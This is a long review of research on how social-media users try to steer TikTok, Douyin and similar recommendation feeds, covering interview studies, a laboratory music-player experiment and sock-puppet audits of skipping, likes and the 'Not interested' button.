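Vera and Ghosh call this experience "algorithmic persistence": unwanted content seems to continue despite a user's serious efforts to remove it. Their recruitment made such stories likely, because they asked volunteers to name content they consistently tried to avoid, and people who had solved the problem with their first few fast skips had little reason to apply. Memory has a similar effect, since people notice the wedding video that appears but not the ones that have stopped appearing. Some of the unwanted videos may also have been so popular that TikTok was showing them to almost everyone.

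An interview can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows what the participant would have seen without the tactic. Kaplan and colleagues ran automated accounts, which can supply that comparison. They also point out that users struggle because, on a platform that relies heavily on implicit signals, it is less clear which actions to take and how well those actions work.

Leaving the app sometimes appeared to work, but the same caution applies. One participant in the Chinese study watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and was then overwhelmed with posts about artificial intelligence. After a break from the app, there were fewer of them. Another person described such breaks as letting the system "cool down". The break may have reduced the number of AI posts, but so may a lull in AI news.

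### Where folk theories come from

People don't know how the software works, so they choose tactics based on folk theories. In a 2021 study of TikTok users, summarised by Li and colleagues, Klug and colleagues found that people often credited a video's spread to engagement, posting time and the number of hashtags. Later interviewees had similar theories about their own feeds, usually based on something they had noticed.

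One of Vera and Ghosh's participants said that a friend used his phone to search for a health topic, and videos about antibiotics stayed in his feed from that day. Another thought a single search had shaped her recommendations for five weeks. She also suspected that the app counted a video as interesting to her if it kept replaying while her phone was lying around. Nearly all participants had friends on TikTok and attributed some recommendations to what those friends sent or watched.

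Users choose tactics that fit their beliefs about the algorithm. Someone who thinks viewing time matters scrolls away fast, and someone who thinks friends' tastes influence the feed becomes careful about whom to follow. One of Vera and Ghosh's participants noted when they followed particular creators and whether the feed changed afterwards, then used these notes to decide whom to unfollow. A participant in Li and colleagues' study noticed when posting that certain tags made her posts more visible, and began searching for those tags to improve what she was shown. Another believed his phone was listening and talked loudly about topics he wanted to see.

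Users draw on other people's opinions as well as their own experience. Cao, Wen and Liu (2025), in *Algorithmic Gossiping*, asked 16 Douyin users in Wuhan to keep diaries for a week in November 2024. Each person spent the first four days trying to fill their feed with a topic that had been absent from it, such as cars or cooking, and the last three trying to remove it. They recorded their tactics, what they thought was happening and whether they told anyone.

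The diarists were much more willing to pass on their own strategies than other people's. They shared 17 of the 20 strategies they had thought of themselves, but only 7 of the 18 they had picked up elsewhere. One man heard from a video blogger that he could change his recommendations through Douyin's settings, but he neither tried the idea nor passed it on because a friend had once told him it wouldn't work.

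By the end, six of the 16 diarists could explain in a structured way how they thought the algorithm worked, and five of those six had often shared their ideas. Cao and colleagues suggest that talking turns hunches into firmer theories, and some diarists said that explaining an idea had made them think it through. The reverse could also be true, since people who already have a theory have more to talk about. A friend's agreement made one woman more confident that her friends' likes affected her feed, though the friend may have known no more than she did.

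The diaries could also help with the *Haikyuu!!* problem, because the same people first added a topic and then tried to remove it, rating their progress each day from 0 to 100%. Cao and colleagues' preliminary results leave out those ratings, so they don't show whether removing a topic was harder than adding one.

### Identity and the For You feed

Some users steer their feed because it is based on inferences about who they are. Simpson and Semaan (2021), in *For You, or For"You"?*, interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ people about TikTok and found that the For You feed supported their identities in some ways and violated them in others. The users responded by developing their own practices. Li and colleagues cite this study as describing people who used particular hashtags and likes to get the feed they wanted.

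In *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm*, Simpson, Hamann and Semaan (2022) asked whether people could "domesticate" TikTok, or fit it into daily life until it became routine. Their participants enjoyed the app but never fully managed this. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok*, this was because one stray click or one video watched for too long seemed enough to change the feed significantly. Simpson said users had to be "constantly vigilant". This study also drew on 16 LGBTQ+ participants, interviewed in 2020, so the two papers may well describe the same people.

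Two cases show a limit of steering that users couldn't overcome by paying closer attention. A Black college student reached gay TikTok but found it mostly white, and could find no Black gay TikTok to move to. An Indigenous woman followed Indigenous creators and enjoyed their videos, but the system also began showing her people who appropriated her culture. Both users had steered the system to the right broad topic, but users can't easily show through a follow or a long view which part of a topic they want, or from whose point of view.

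Two of Vera and Ghosh's participants thought they were shown misogynistic or otherwise objectionable material because they disagreed with it. Videos criticising a clip often include the clip, so watching the criticism to the end could lead the algorithm to recommend more of both.

Other users thought that TikTok's algorithm filtered out certain social identities, including their own. *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity* (2021), by Nadia Karizat and colleagues, named this belief the "identity strainer theory". People who hold it may like a video or follow a creator to keep a group visible in their own feed, and sometimes in other people's. One of Vera and Ghosh's interviewees followed Black creators who made videos about racial justice so that TikTok would show more of those videos. If TikTok does so, it gives that user what they asked for, whether or not the theory is true.

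In a thesis based partly on 11 interviews with young queer TikTok users, Arseneault (2025) examines how they imagine the app's algorithms and how personalisation has helped form communities such as Queer TikTok.

### Dissatisfaction, habit and control

Li and colleagues describe feed customisation as something people turn to when recommendations disappoint them. Dong (2025), however, surveyed 280 Xiaohongshu users for a master's dissertation, *The Bidirectional Domestication Game*, and found that users who were more satisfied with their recommendations reported slightly more use of evasive tactics, such as trying to confuse the algorithm. Constructive tactics, such as liking preferred content, had no clear connection with satisfaction but were more common among frequent users and people who felt they understood the algorithm.

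Dong suggests that steering may improve people's feeds and so make them more satisfied, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that. The results also need caution because nearly four in five respondents used the app daily, which may help explain why 94% reported trying to influence their feed in some way. The dissertation is also inconsistent about worries over filter bubbles. They are the strongest predictor of evasive tactics in its regression table, yet Dong concludes that they had no significant influence. Still, the result on satisfaction is consistent with people adjusting their feeds out of habit, not just when something goes wrong.

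Users can feel able to influence a feed without feeling in charge of it. The young women in *The For You Effect*, a master's thesis about TikTok, felt they had trained their algorithm over time but still lacked full control over what appeared. *Riding the short video wave* (2025) distinguished four states of engagement among 25 young Douyin users, in an analysis centred on their sense of agency, or feeling of control.

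Older people may want control over their time. *Negotiating algorithmic time* (2026) uses interviews with older Chinese adults to examine how they negotiate time with Douyin, a subject that research on content selection has tended to neglect. Time also came up among Li and colleagues' mostly young participants. Some left an app for a while to avoid depending on its feed, and those who turned off personalisation did so partly to avoid addiction. A person with that aim may want slightly less appealing recommendations, which none of the four aims in the Chinese study quite covers.

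## A laboratory test with a music player

Surveys and interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. Cen and colleagues recorded behaviour instead. They built a simple music player, told randomly chosen groups different things about how it worked, and compared what the groups did.

The test follows from their model, in which only strategic users care what the algorithm counts and whether it will recommend anything later. The researchers couldn't see how much anyone liked a song, so they couldn't tell whether a particular skip was sincere. But random assignment makes the groups' tastes similar on average, so if groups that hear the same kind of music behave very differently, the difference must come from what the researchers told them.

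### Two sessions and six sets of instructions

The player had buttons to like, dislike, skip and restart a song, and listeners could jump to any point in it. The researchers stocked the player with 196 top songs from 16 genres, which they bought from iTunes in March 2023.

The researchers recruited 750 people within a few hours, according to *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, their own account on the website of CloudResearch, the recruiter. They then removed 28 people with technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks, and 15 whose likes, dislikes, skips or listening times were more than four standard deviations from the average, leaving 657. Removing the last 15 is debatable, because the instructions may have caused some of their extreme behavior. If so, the exclusions hid part of what the study was meant to detect.

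At the start, each participant read one of two descriptions of the study. Half read that the researchers were testing a music discovery algorithm that would learn their preferences from how they interacted with songs. This description also said that participants would later give feedback on the algorithm's recommendations. The other half read that the researchers wanted to learn what music the general population likes. Cen and colleagues call this the incentive condition, since only the first half had a personal reason to teach the software their tastes.

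Everyone then had a five-minute warm-up listening session, in which they were told to behave as they would on a service like Spotify or Pandora.

Before a second five-minute session, the researchers randomly gave each person one of three messages about the algorithm. Some people read the warm-up instruction again. Others read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes than it had in the warm-up, and the rest read that it would pay more attention to dwell time. Cen and colleagues call the assigned message the information condition. With two descriptions of the study and three messages, there were six groups.

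The main results come from the second session. Before collecting data, the researchers registered the outcomes they would measure: the number of songs a person liked or disliked, skips within the first five seconds of a song, other clicks on the player's controls, such as pausing or jumping ahead ("dashboard clicks"), and the average and spread of listening time per song.

### Why the songs had to be random

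The player chose songs at random in both sessions, whatever the listener did, so all six groups heard the same mix on average. If the player had learned from listeners' behavior, people who read that likes count might have pressed like more often and received more songs they enjoyed. Those better songs could have led to still more likes, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the message from the effect of the music.

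The drawback is that participants never saw their signals affect the recommendations. Someone who liked three punk songs and then heard a country ballad could reasonably have concluded that their likes had no effect. On a real service, people form beliefs about the algorithm by watching how their feed responds, but this experiment gave them a sentence of instructions instead. It therefore can't show whether steering gets people better recommendations.

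### What the instructions changed

The table gives the differences between groups. The two middle columns compare the people who received each message with those who received no new information, and the last column compares people who expected personal recommendations with those who did not.

| Outcome in the second session | Message: likes count | Message: dwell time counts | Recommendations promised |
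|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Fast skips | No clear change | No clear change | 3.0 more |
| Dashboard clicks | No clear change | No clear change | 6.9 more |
| Average listening time per song | No clear change | No clear change | Shorter |
| Spread of listening times | Narrower (p = .06) | Wider (p = .06) | Narrower |

The messages had a large effect on ratings. People who read that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who read that dwell time mattered rated 6.4, although the player worked identically for both groups. That is a ratio of about 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9.

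Some people took up rating or dropped it altogether. Of those who received no new information, 15% rated at most one song, compared with 4% of those who read that likes count and 23% of those who read that dwell time counts. Cen and colleagues point out that average effects can't reveal how many participants were strategic. But the gap between 4% and 23% implies that, sampling error aside, at least 19% of people would behave differently depending on which of the two messages they read.

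The researchers expected the spread of dwell times to be more informative than the average. A listener who wants to signal through dwell time would stay longer with favourites and leave other songs sooner, and the two changes could cancel out in the average. The spread moved in the expected directions, but neither change was statistically significant at the 5% level after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

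Promising people recommendations made them more active in general. They rated more songs, skipped faster, used the controls more and spent roughly a fifth to a quarter less time on each song. Unlike the messages, the promise did not get people who otherwise hardly rated anything to rate more. About 15% rated at most one song with or without it. The promise had more effect on active listeners, and raised the share of people who rated more than 20 songs from 6% to 17%.

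Part of this increase arises because people who leave songs sooner hear more of them in the five-minute session and so have more chances to press a button. The published regressions imply that people who expected recommendations gave nearly 50% more ratings but also heard about 30% more songs. The share of songs they rated was only slightly higher, and neither that difference nor the difference in the share they skipped quickly was significant at the 5% level.

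Cen and colleagues report these shares in an appendix and write that they do not change the interpretation. That is defensible, since a strategic listener might well hurry through songs to give the software more feedback. But the promise seems to have changed people's pace much more than their willingness to rate a given song. The messages did change that willingness, since their effect on ratings is just as clear when measured as a share of songs. People who read that likes matter also quickly skipped a smaller share of songs, as if they were replacing one signal with another.

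### Who responded, and who noticed

The researchers had planned to look separately at people under 25 and at TikTok users, expecting both groups to steer more. But only 72 participants were under 25, and the final questionnaire omitted the TikTok question by mistake. So they instead divided participants by age, at 35, and by whether they used music recommendation services such as Spotify more than once a week.

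| Extra actions when recommendations were promised | Under 35 | Over 35 | Frequent users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | 2.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Fast skips | 5.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Dashboard clicks | 2.7 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 0.1 |

Older participants responded to the promise too, mostly through ratings and the controls, while younger ones relied more on fast skips. Only the difference in fast skips is statistically significant (p = .03). Cen and colleagues suggest that younger people think more about dwell time because they are used to TikTok, where watch time matters a lot. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Both age groups rated more songs when they read that likes matter and fewer when they read that dwell time matters.

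Frequent users responded more strongly to the promise on all three measures, as expected if people steer because they value good recommendations, but only the difference in ratings is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 452 frequent users and 200 infrequent ones, the estimates are imprecise.

After the sessions, 53% of participants said they had probably or definitely changed how they interacted with songs from one session to the next. Agreement was 23 percentage points higher among people who read that likes matter, and 16 points higher among those who read that dwell time matters, than among those who received no new information. But the regression implies that about 40% of this last group also reported a change, which for some may have come from getting used to the player.

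The question could also miss strategic listeners, because anyone who steered the same way from the warm-up onward could truthfully answer that nothing had changed. This probably happened, since people learned about the recommendations before the warm-up. Adjusting for warm-up behaviour removes most of the promise's effect on fast skips and dashboard clicks, which suggests that the groups already differed in the first session. The 53% suggests that many people noticed themselves adapting, but it doesn't measure how many steered.

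### Did participants just follow the hints?

A participant who reads that the algorithm uses likes may take this as a request to press like. Psychologists call this an experimenter demand effect, in which people work out what the researchers hope to see and then do it. A paid participant who wanted to do the job properly but had no interest in the recommendations could have produced the same rise in ratings. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to think that this does not explain their results.

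One is that the promise of recommendations had effects of its own. Each participant saw only one description of the study, so they were unlikely to guess what was being compared, and neither description said which actions mattered. The promise still changed all five main outcomes, including dashboard clicks, which the instructions never mentioned.

This is a good answer to the idea that people were obeying specific cues. But the two descriptions differed in more than the promise. One told people that an algorithm would learn from their interactions and that they would have to comment on its choices. This gave them a reason to interact more and pay closer attention even if they didn't want new music. The phrase "music discovery" may also have encouraged people to sample many songs. A cleaner test would give everyone the same account of the study's purpose and vary only who receives recommendations.

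The researchers also point to changes in behaviour that the messages did not mention. The most convincing evidence in the experiment is that people who read that dwell time counts gave fewer likes and dislikes. Someone who was merely obeying the message would have changed only how long they listened. To cut back on ratings, participants must have assumed that music services normally use them and inferred that this one now relied on them less. A helpful participant with no stake in the outcome could have made the same inference, so the result is better evidence that people reason about algorithms than of why they do it.

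According to the paper's discussion, variation in dwell time changed "significantly" among people who had read that likes matter. But the results section reports p = .06 for this effect, which was not significant after correction, so it adds little evidence.

Cen and colleagues' remaining argument is that a demand effect would be unlikely to produce opposite responses in younger and older participants, because the instructions had nothing to do with age. According to the discussion, younger participants who expected recommendations used more fast skips and fewer likes, and older participants did the opposite. But their table shows that both age groups gave more ratings and made more fast skips. Only the sizes of the increases differed, and for ratings the difference is not statistically significant. Even a real difference wouldn't rule out a demand effect, since younger and older participants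 may have different ideas about how to be helpful.

### The missing interaction

If people adapt to an algorithm to get better recommendations, those who expect none have nothing to gain from adapting, and the model predicts that they will behave naively. Cen and colleagues therefore expected the messages about what the algorithm counts to have a stronger effect on participants who were promised recommendations, but they found no clear difference. Reading that likes count raised ratings by about the same proportion in both halves of the sample.

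The researchers call this surprising and suggest that people brought assumptions from other services. Participants who expected recommendations may have done more of what they believed works everywhere, mainly pressing buttons, whatever the message said. Those who expected none may have kept their Spotify habits, even though these served no purpose in the experiment.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) gives some support to the idea of habit. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Participants who believed their choices would train an AI gave up money to make the AI fairer. They returned two or three days later and, GovTech reports, played the same way even after the researchers had told them they were no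 longer training anything.

But cooperation explains the missing interaction equally well. The participants who expected no recommendations had read that the study was about what people like. Many may have wanted to help, so they used whichever signal the researchers said the algorithm tracked. That would be strategic in a loose sense, but they wouldn't have been steering their own feeds. Treiman and colleagues' results leave a similar doubt about motive. Kool said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the players "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and might have been following their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

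The experiment was also too small to rule out the interaction. Given the margin of error, the message about likes could have mattered several times as much to people who expected recommendations as to others, or only a fraction as much. Not finding an interaction leaves the motive uncertain, but it doesn't refute the strategic account.

### More feedback or false feedback?

Hannah Li, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that when users avoid videos they would like, the data are "not representative of the user's true preferences".

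The experiment did not show that anyone rated songs dishonestly. Its main outcome adds likes and dislikes together, and the researchers had no separate measure of which songs each person enjoyed. Rating every song honestly would therefore raise the total as much as rating every song dishonestly. The simpler explanation for the results is that people tried to give the software more information in the time available. Cen and colleagues write that participants who expected recommendations sifted through songs quickly to provide more feedback. The clear cases of misleading signals come from the survey answers, such as the one from a participant who gave a like to a song they hated in order to hear more punk.

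Listeners also have less reason to mislead an algorithm than many other people do. Job applicants want a favourable decision whether or not they are the best candidate. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people who believe an AI is assessing them present themselves as more analytical, because they think AI values that. Money can also tempt people to mislead an algorithm. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment in Kenya with an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. Decision rules that accounted for how hard it was to manipulate this behaviour performed substantially better than standard ones.

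Someone who wants music recommendations usually benefits when the system learns their tastes. The main exception is when the system would overreact to an honest signal, as with the user who skips a cat video to avoid a feed full of cats. Participants in the experiment had little reason to fear this, because their actions did not affect the songs in each session and they got personal recommendations only at the end. The experiment was therefore a poor setting for finding withheld likes, and not finding them there is weak evidence that they are rare on real services.

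Honest feedback can mislead a platform too if people's beliefs affect how much they give. All the groups drew their songs from the same pool, yet those who expected recommendations spent much less time on each song. A company that used listening time to measure enjoyment would conclude that this group had heard worse music. It would make a similar mistake if it took missing ratings as indifference, because people who had read that dwell time counts rated far fewer songs. Both conclusions would be wrong whether participants wanted better recommendations or wanted to please the researchers.

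### Later versions and newer experiments

The team presented the study at a computer science and economics conference in 2024. Hannah Li (2026) lists it on her January CV as a working paper under minor revision at *Management Science*.

Some figures differ between versions. In an earlier draft, Cen and colleagues wrote that 60% of participants who expected recommendations reported strategizing during the experiment. In the later version, they give 53% for the whole sample and describe it more cautiously as the share who reported changing their behaviour. In the abstract for a talk at Yale in October 2025, they say that people who expected personal recommendations gave explicit feedback "6.9 times more", and that people who read that dwell time matters used the like and dislike buttons "3.2 times less". These look like differences in counts reworded as multiples, since 6.9 is the number of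 extra dashboard clicks in the paper.

No one appears to have published a replication. The survey by Peng and colleagues builds on the experiment, but it asks people what they do rather than observing them. The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* observed users on a live platform, but they weren't trying to steer its recommendations.

Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, registered a plan for a laboratory study that would measure how far watch time departs from stated preference, which Cen and colleagues could not check with the music player. The researchers would ask at least 1,000 young women how much they would pay to keep certain kinds of video, such as weight-loss content, out of a feed, and would put a small fraction of these choices into effect to encourage honest answers. Participants would then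 watch randomly ordered TikTok videos for ten minutes, skipping and replaying as they liked. The researchers do not plan to vary what participants believe about the algorithm, so a gap between stated preference and watch time could reflect weak self-control as easily as strategy. The registration listed no results as of January 2026.

Noy and Rao (2026) registered *Social Media Viewership Experiment* in September 2026. In the study, 500 people scroll through random TikTok videos for 20 minutes. Some had previously given the researchers their viewing histories, and their feeds include recent videos from creators they had seen before. The public description mentions no variation in beliefs about the algorithm either.

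Telling people that their behaviour will train an AI can change how they behave, which is a practical problem for any such experiment. Privacy rules increasingly require organisations to make this disclosure, and Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) examine its effect in *Opting In?*. People who agree to provide training data may also differ from those who refuse, so a study of willing participants may not describe everyone else.

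Cen and colleagues would like future experiments to let people form their own beliefs about an algorithm by using it repeatedly. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a platform that could make this easier. It lets researchers build a video service that resembles TikTok and control how it recommends videos. In a trial, everyone's home feed drew evenly from five categories, while the recommendations beside each video followed different rules at different times. People watched for longer in total when those recommendations favoured similar videos. To test for steering, researchers could give one group a version that responds to likes and another a version that responds to watch time, without telling either group which it had. They could then show both groups the same random videos and see whether people still behaved according to what they had learned.

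## Tests on live services: whether the tactics work

The laboratory experiment couldn't show whether steering works, because the music player didn't respond to what participants did. To test that, most researchers run sock-puppet audits on live services. They create accounts, control what each one does and record what the service recommends to it. An audit can show that a tactic removes cooking videos from a feed, but not that anyone would enjoy the feed more, because the accounts don't belong to real users with tastes of their own.

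The audit by Kaplan and colleagues comes closest to testing the tactics people say they use. It used TikTok's mobile app, while most earlier audits used the website. About two-thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, and some actions on the website may not register at all.

### Copied accounts on TikTok

A feed changes over time regardless of what its owner does, so comparing one account's feed before and after a tactic proves little. Kaplan and colleagues instead copied one account's viewing history onto several new accounts. Because the copies started alike, later differences between their feeds would reflect, apart from chance, how each account was used next. The researchers recorded the data the app sent to TikTok as videos were watched and skipped on the original account, then sent the same data on behalf of the new accounts. To check the method, they made four copies of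 an account used to watch cooking videos and looked at the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each account. The copies had about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than three other new accounts.

The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, in three phases of 200 videos each. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through the For You feed, watching videos on the topic in full and skipping the rest. In the second phase, copies of that account showed disinterest, either by skipping or by pressing "Not interested". In the third, some copies kept showing disinterest while others went back to watching videos on the topic. The researchers repeated the sequence five times for each topic, for fifteen runs in total.

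| Topic | Share of the feed after watching the topic | Share for an account that skipped everything |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

Getting more of a topic was clearly easy. The account that skipped everything saw 3 betting videos in 200, while the one that watched betting videos saw 89. The researchers used ChatGPT to decide which videos were on topic. It agreed with human raters on about 94% to 96% of videos but missed roughly a fifth of those about cooking, so the cooking figures are probably a little low.

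### Skipping or pressing "Not interested"

Kaplan and colleagues first ran a pilot on cooking to compare ways of getting rid of a topic, using two copied accounts for each behaviour.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cut the share roughly in half. The button cut it by 84%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no history. Both figures are averages across 200 videos, including early ones shown before the change in behaviour had much time to take effect.

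The skipping accounts left every video within two seconds, whatever its topic, so TikTok had no contrast to learn from. A user who leaves cooking videos at once but stays for comedy would provide one. Part of the fall to 16% may just reflect how an interest fades when the account stops supporting it. Selective skipping could work better, especially if the user finds something else to watch. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that real users may skip selectively and so improve their feeds in a way the audit didn't capture.

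The accounts that pressed the "Not interested" button watched each cooking video first, and watching is itself a sign of interest. Pressing the button straight away might therefore have an even larger effect, but the audit didn't test that.

In ten of the fifteen full runs, accounts that used the "Not Interested" button received significantly fewer topic videos than accounts that skipped them (three of the five cooking runs, three of the five fitness runs and four of the five betting runs). In the other five, skipping did about as well. In Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?*, Levi Kaplan advised people to use the button but warned that unwanted content could still dominate their feeds. TikTok puts the button in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video, so users have to find it first.

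Agreement between runs is better evidence than any single run's result. The significance test treats the 200 videos in a feed as independent, but each video an account watches or skips can affect the ones that follow. Two accounts that behave identically could therefore get feeds that differ by more than the test allows for.

The results are fairly encouraging for people who prefer to swipe past unwanted videos. The snowboarder in the Chinese interviews thought swiping made the button unnecessary. If TikTok resembles Douyin in this respect, he was right that swiping works, but in the pilot, swiping left more than three times as much of the topic in the feed as the button did.

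### When an account starts watching again

In the third phase, Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" when an account that had gone back to watching the topic received significantly more of it than a matching account still showing disinterest.

| Topic | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
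| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

These figures don't show that the button's effect wears off on its own, because no account in the audit stopped pressing "Not interested" and then left the topic alone. Northeastern Global News opens its article by reporting that topics may reappear "within minutes after stopping", meaning after users stop pressing the button. But the accounts in the audit also started watching the topic again, and TikTok responded to that.

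Whether a relapse is a fault depends on the user. A person who tires of cooking videos in March and enjoys them again in June would want the feed to adapt. Someone trying to give up gambling might watch a few betting videos on a bad evening and want TikTok to ignore them. TikTok receives the same signal from both. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what it promises is a "dark pattern", or deceptive design, and violates the EU's Digital Services Act. The third phase gives only limited support for that charge, because the accounts had contradicted their own instructions. TikTok had not replied to the outlet when the article appeared.

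Relapses were rarer after "Not interested" than after skipping, which Kaplan and colleagues take as evidence that the button does more to limit future exposure. But the button often removed more of a topic from the feed than skipping did, so relapses may have been rarer simply because accounts had fewer chances to resume watching. This could also explain why betting returned less often than cooking, which is common even in unpersonalised feeds. Accounts that did not relapse within 200 videos might have done so over a month.

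### Dwell time in real people's feeds

Automated accounts keep engaging with a single topic, unlike real users, whose interests vary. Donated viewing histories show what happens to people with ordinary habits, but researchers can't control what those people do.

The Washington Post analysed the histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, according to FlowingData (2025). It estimated how many skips it takes to cancel the effect of watching one video in full. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives the averages as 1.3 skips for videos about cats or politics and 2.2 for videos about mental health. A TikTok spokesperson criticised the method as incomplete. The estimate is also weakened because people chose what to watch and skip. Those who watched mental health videos may also have searched for the subject or talked about it with friends on the app, which would make the subject look harder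 to remove.

If the figure for cats is roughly right, users have less reason to skip a video they would enjoy. A user who fears a feed full of cats could watch the cat video and then skip the next one or two, losing little unless those videos are just as good. Users have more reason to be careful from the start with mental health videos.

Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, collected several months of viewing history from each of 100 TikTok users. They used an AI model to describe the images and sound of 2.65 million videos numerically, then sorted the videos into 100 groups. On a typical day, a user spent about half their viewing time on five groups. By the next day, about four of those five had changed. Over six months, a user's top five groups took up only about a fifth of their viewing time.

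This suggests that a narrow feed need not stay narrow. But the groups don't correspond neatly to topics. One is people talking into microphones, and another is people talking to the camera while they cook. A user could see politics in several groups, so the topics they see may change less than the groups do. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of dwell time, because the hours a person spends on a group depend on both what TikTok shows them and what they choose to watch.

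Feeds change from day to day, which makes it hard for users to judge their own tactics. Someone who searches for pottery on Monday to escape a run of gossip videos will probably have a different feed on Tuesday whether or not the search helped.

In these histories, users also left about half of the videos within the first tenth of their length. A skip meant as a message is therefore one among many ordinary skips and may be a less unusual signal than the user imagines, though Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest it can still have an effect.

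### Liking, following and watching twice

Earlier audits tried to rank the signals. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), Boeker and Urman ran pairs of automated accounts on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. One account in each pair performed an action, such as following a creator, while the other only scrolled. The researchers judged a signal to be stronger the more the two feeds diverged, compared with pairs in which neither account performed an action.

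Following a creator had the largest effect on the feed. In the paper's results, watching some videos for longer ranked only marginally above liking, and the abstract gives those two in the opposite order. Chance also played a large part. About two-thirds of the videos in a pair of accounts' feeds differed even when neither account did anything special.

Boeker and Urman pointed out that a user can remove a like or unfollow a creator, but "one can not 'unwatch' a video". They worried that a person who lingered on disturbing material would be unable to undo the consequences. The Washington Post's estimate suggests that later skips can offset a view, though they don't remove it from the record.

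Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated much of this work in January and February 2025 and got a different ranking. Watching was now the strongest signal, then following, then liking. The effects were small on the measure used for this comparison. When one account watched some videos for longer than its twin, the similarity between their feeds fell by only one or two percentage points.

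Their results on viewing time apply to one tactic from the surveys, watching a video twice to signal interest to the algorithm. Playing videos of interest twice had only slightly more effect than playing them once. Playing them four times had a strong effect, and playing only part of them had little. A single extra viewing may therefore be mostly wasted effort, at least on the website, and few people would watch a video four times.

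The findings on likes are much less certain. At first, accounts that liked videos matching their assigned interests received a falling share of such videos. After about 1,000 videos, the share rose sharply and overtook that of accounts that watched matching videos for longer. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok responds to likes by exploring other topics before settling on the user's interests. But when they requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law, the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the mobile app appeared as expected. The system may never have taken the test accounts' likes and follows into account, in which case they can't explain the pattern.

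Both teams also tested liking videos at random. Boeker and Urman found that this changed feeds less than liking videos that fitted a set of interests. Mosnar and colleagues' accounts liked 10 random videos out of every 250, and their feeds seemed to become more exploratory but no more personal. Someone trying to be unpredictable would want roughly this result, but it might also occur if the likes hadn't registered.

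A test on the mobile app gives better evidence that likes can help steer a feed. In *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025), software liked videos on a chosen topic and skipped the rest. After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos was seeing three times as many of them as an account that only scrolled, and an account that liked sports videos was seeing twice as many sports videos. These rates held for another 50 videos while the accounts scrolled past everything. But the researchers ran each topic only once, and because the accounts combined likes with skips, the test can't show how much the likes contributed.

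Le and colleagues also tried to steer by mood. Liking sad videos on any subject produced no more sad videos than scrolling did, although liking sad videos about cats or mental health did produce more of them. On this evidence, a TikTok user whose feed has become too dark would do better to like comedy or animal videos, as one survey respondent did, than to like cheerful videos of every kind. The mental health result is also consistent with the Washington Post's finding that this subject is hard to shift. When the mental health account stopped liking videos, its feed had twice as much sad mental health content as the comparison account's, and by the end of the run it had three times as much.

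Masood and colleagues' study of donated histories seems at first to contradict these findings. They examined about 83,000 likes and found that the ten videos after a like resembled the liked video less than the ten before it. They found the same pattern for shares. They conclude that likes and shares have very little influence on later recommendations, contrary to what many users believe.

That conclusion goes too far. As the researchers note, people may be more inclined to like a video when they have just seen several similar ones. If so, similarity would fall afterwards even if the like had some effect. TikTok also loads videos in batches, of 5 to 11 at a time in Masood and colleagues' browser sessions and about 30 in Boeker and Urman's, so it had probably chosen many of the next ten before the user pressed the button. The histories are good evidence that a like doesn't transform the feed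 within a few swipes, but we can't tell from them what the same person would have seen over the following week without the like.

### Why the results date quickly

Mosnar and colleagues expected to repeat the earlier audits by reusing published methods and code, but the work took about nine person-months. One team's code lacked essential parts, and they could not access another's through its link. Boeker and Urman's accounts had followed a sports event held in 2021, so Mosnar and colleagues had to choose new interests. TikTok's page structure changed several times during the work, and the feed had many more livestreams and advertisements than before. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and fifteen more afterwards.

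They also found a design flaw in some earlier tests, in which accounts watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. This could help explain one of Boeker and Urman's odd results, that watching only a quarter of a video sometimes made feeds diverge more than watching three-quarters.

Whether a test detects personalisation also depends on the measure used. If personalisation leads to more specialised videos, their average popularity should fall. In Mosnar and colleagues' audit, it also fell for most of the accounts that showed no particular interests, so this measure often failed to distinguish them from the accounts that did. A measure based on hashtags did show a difference.

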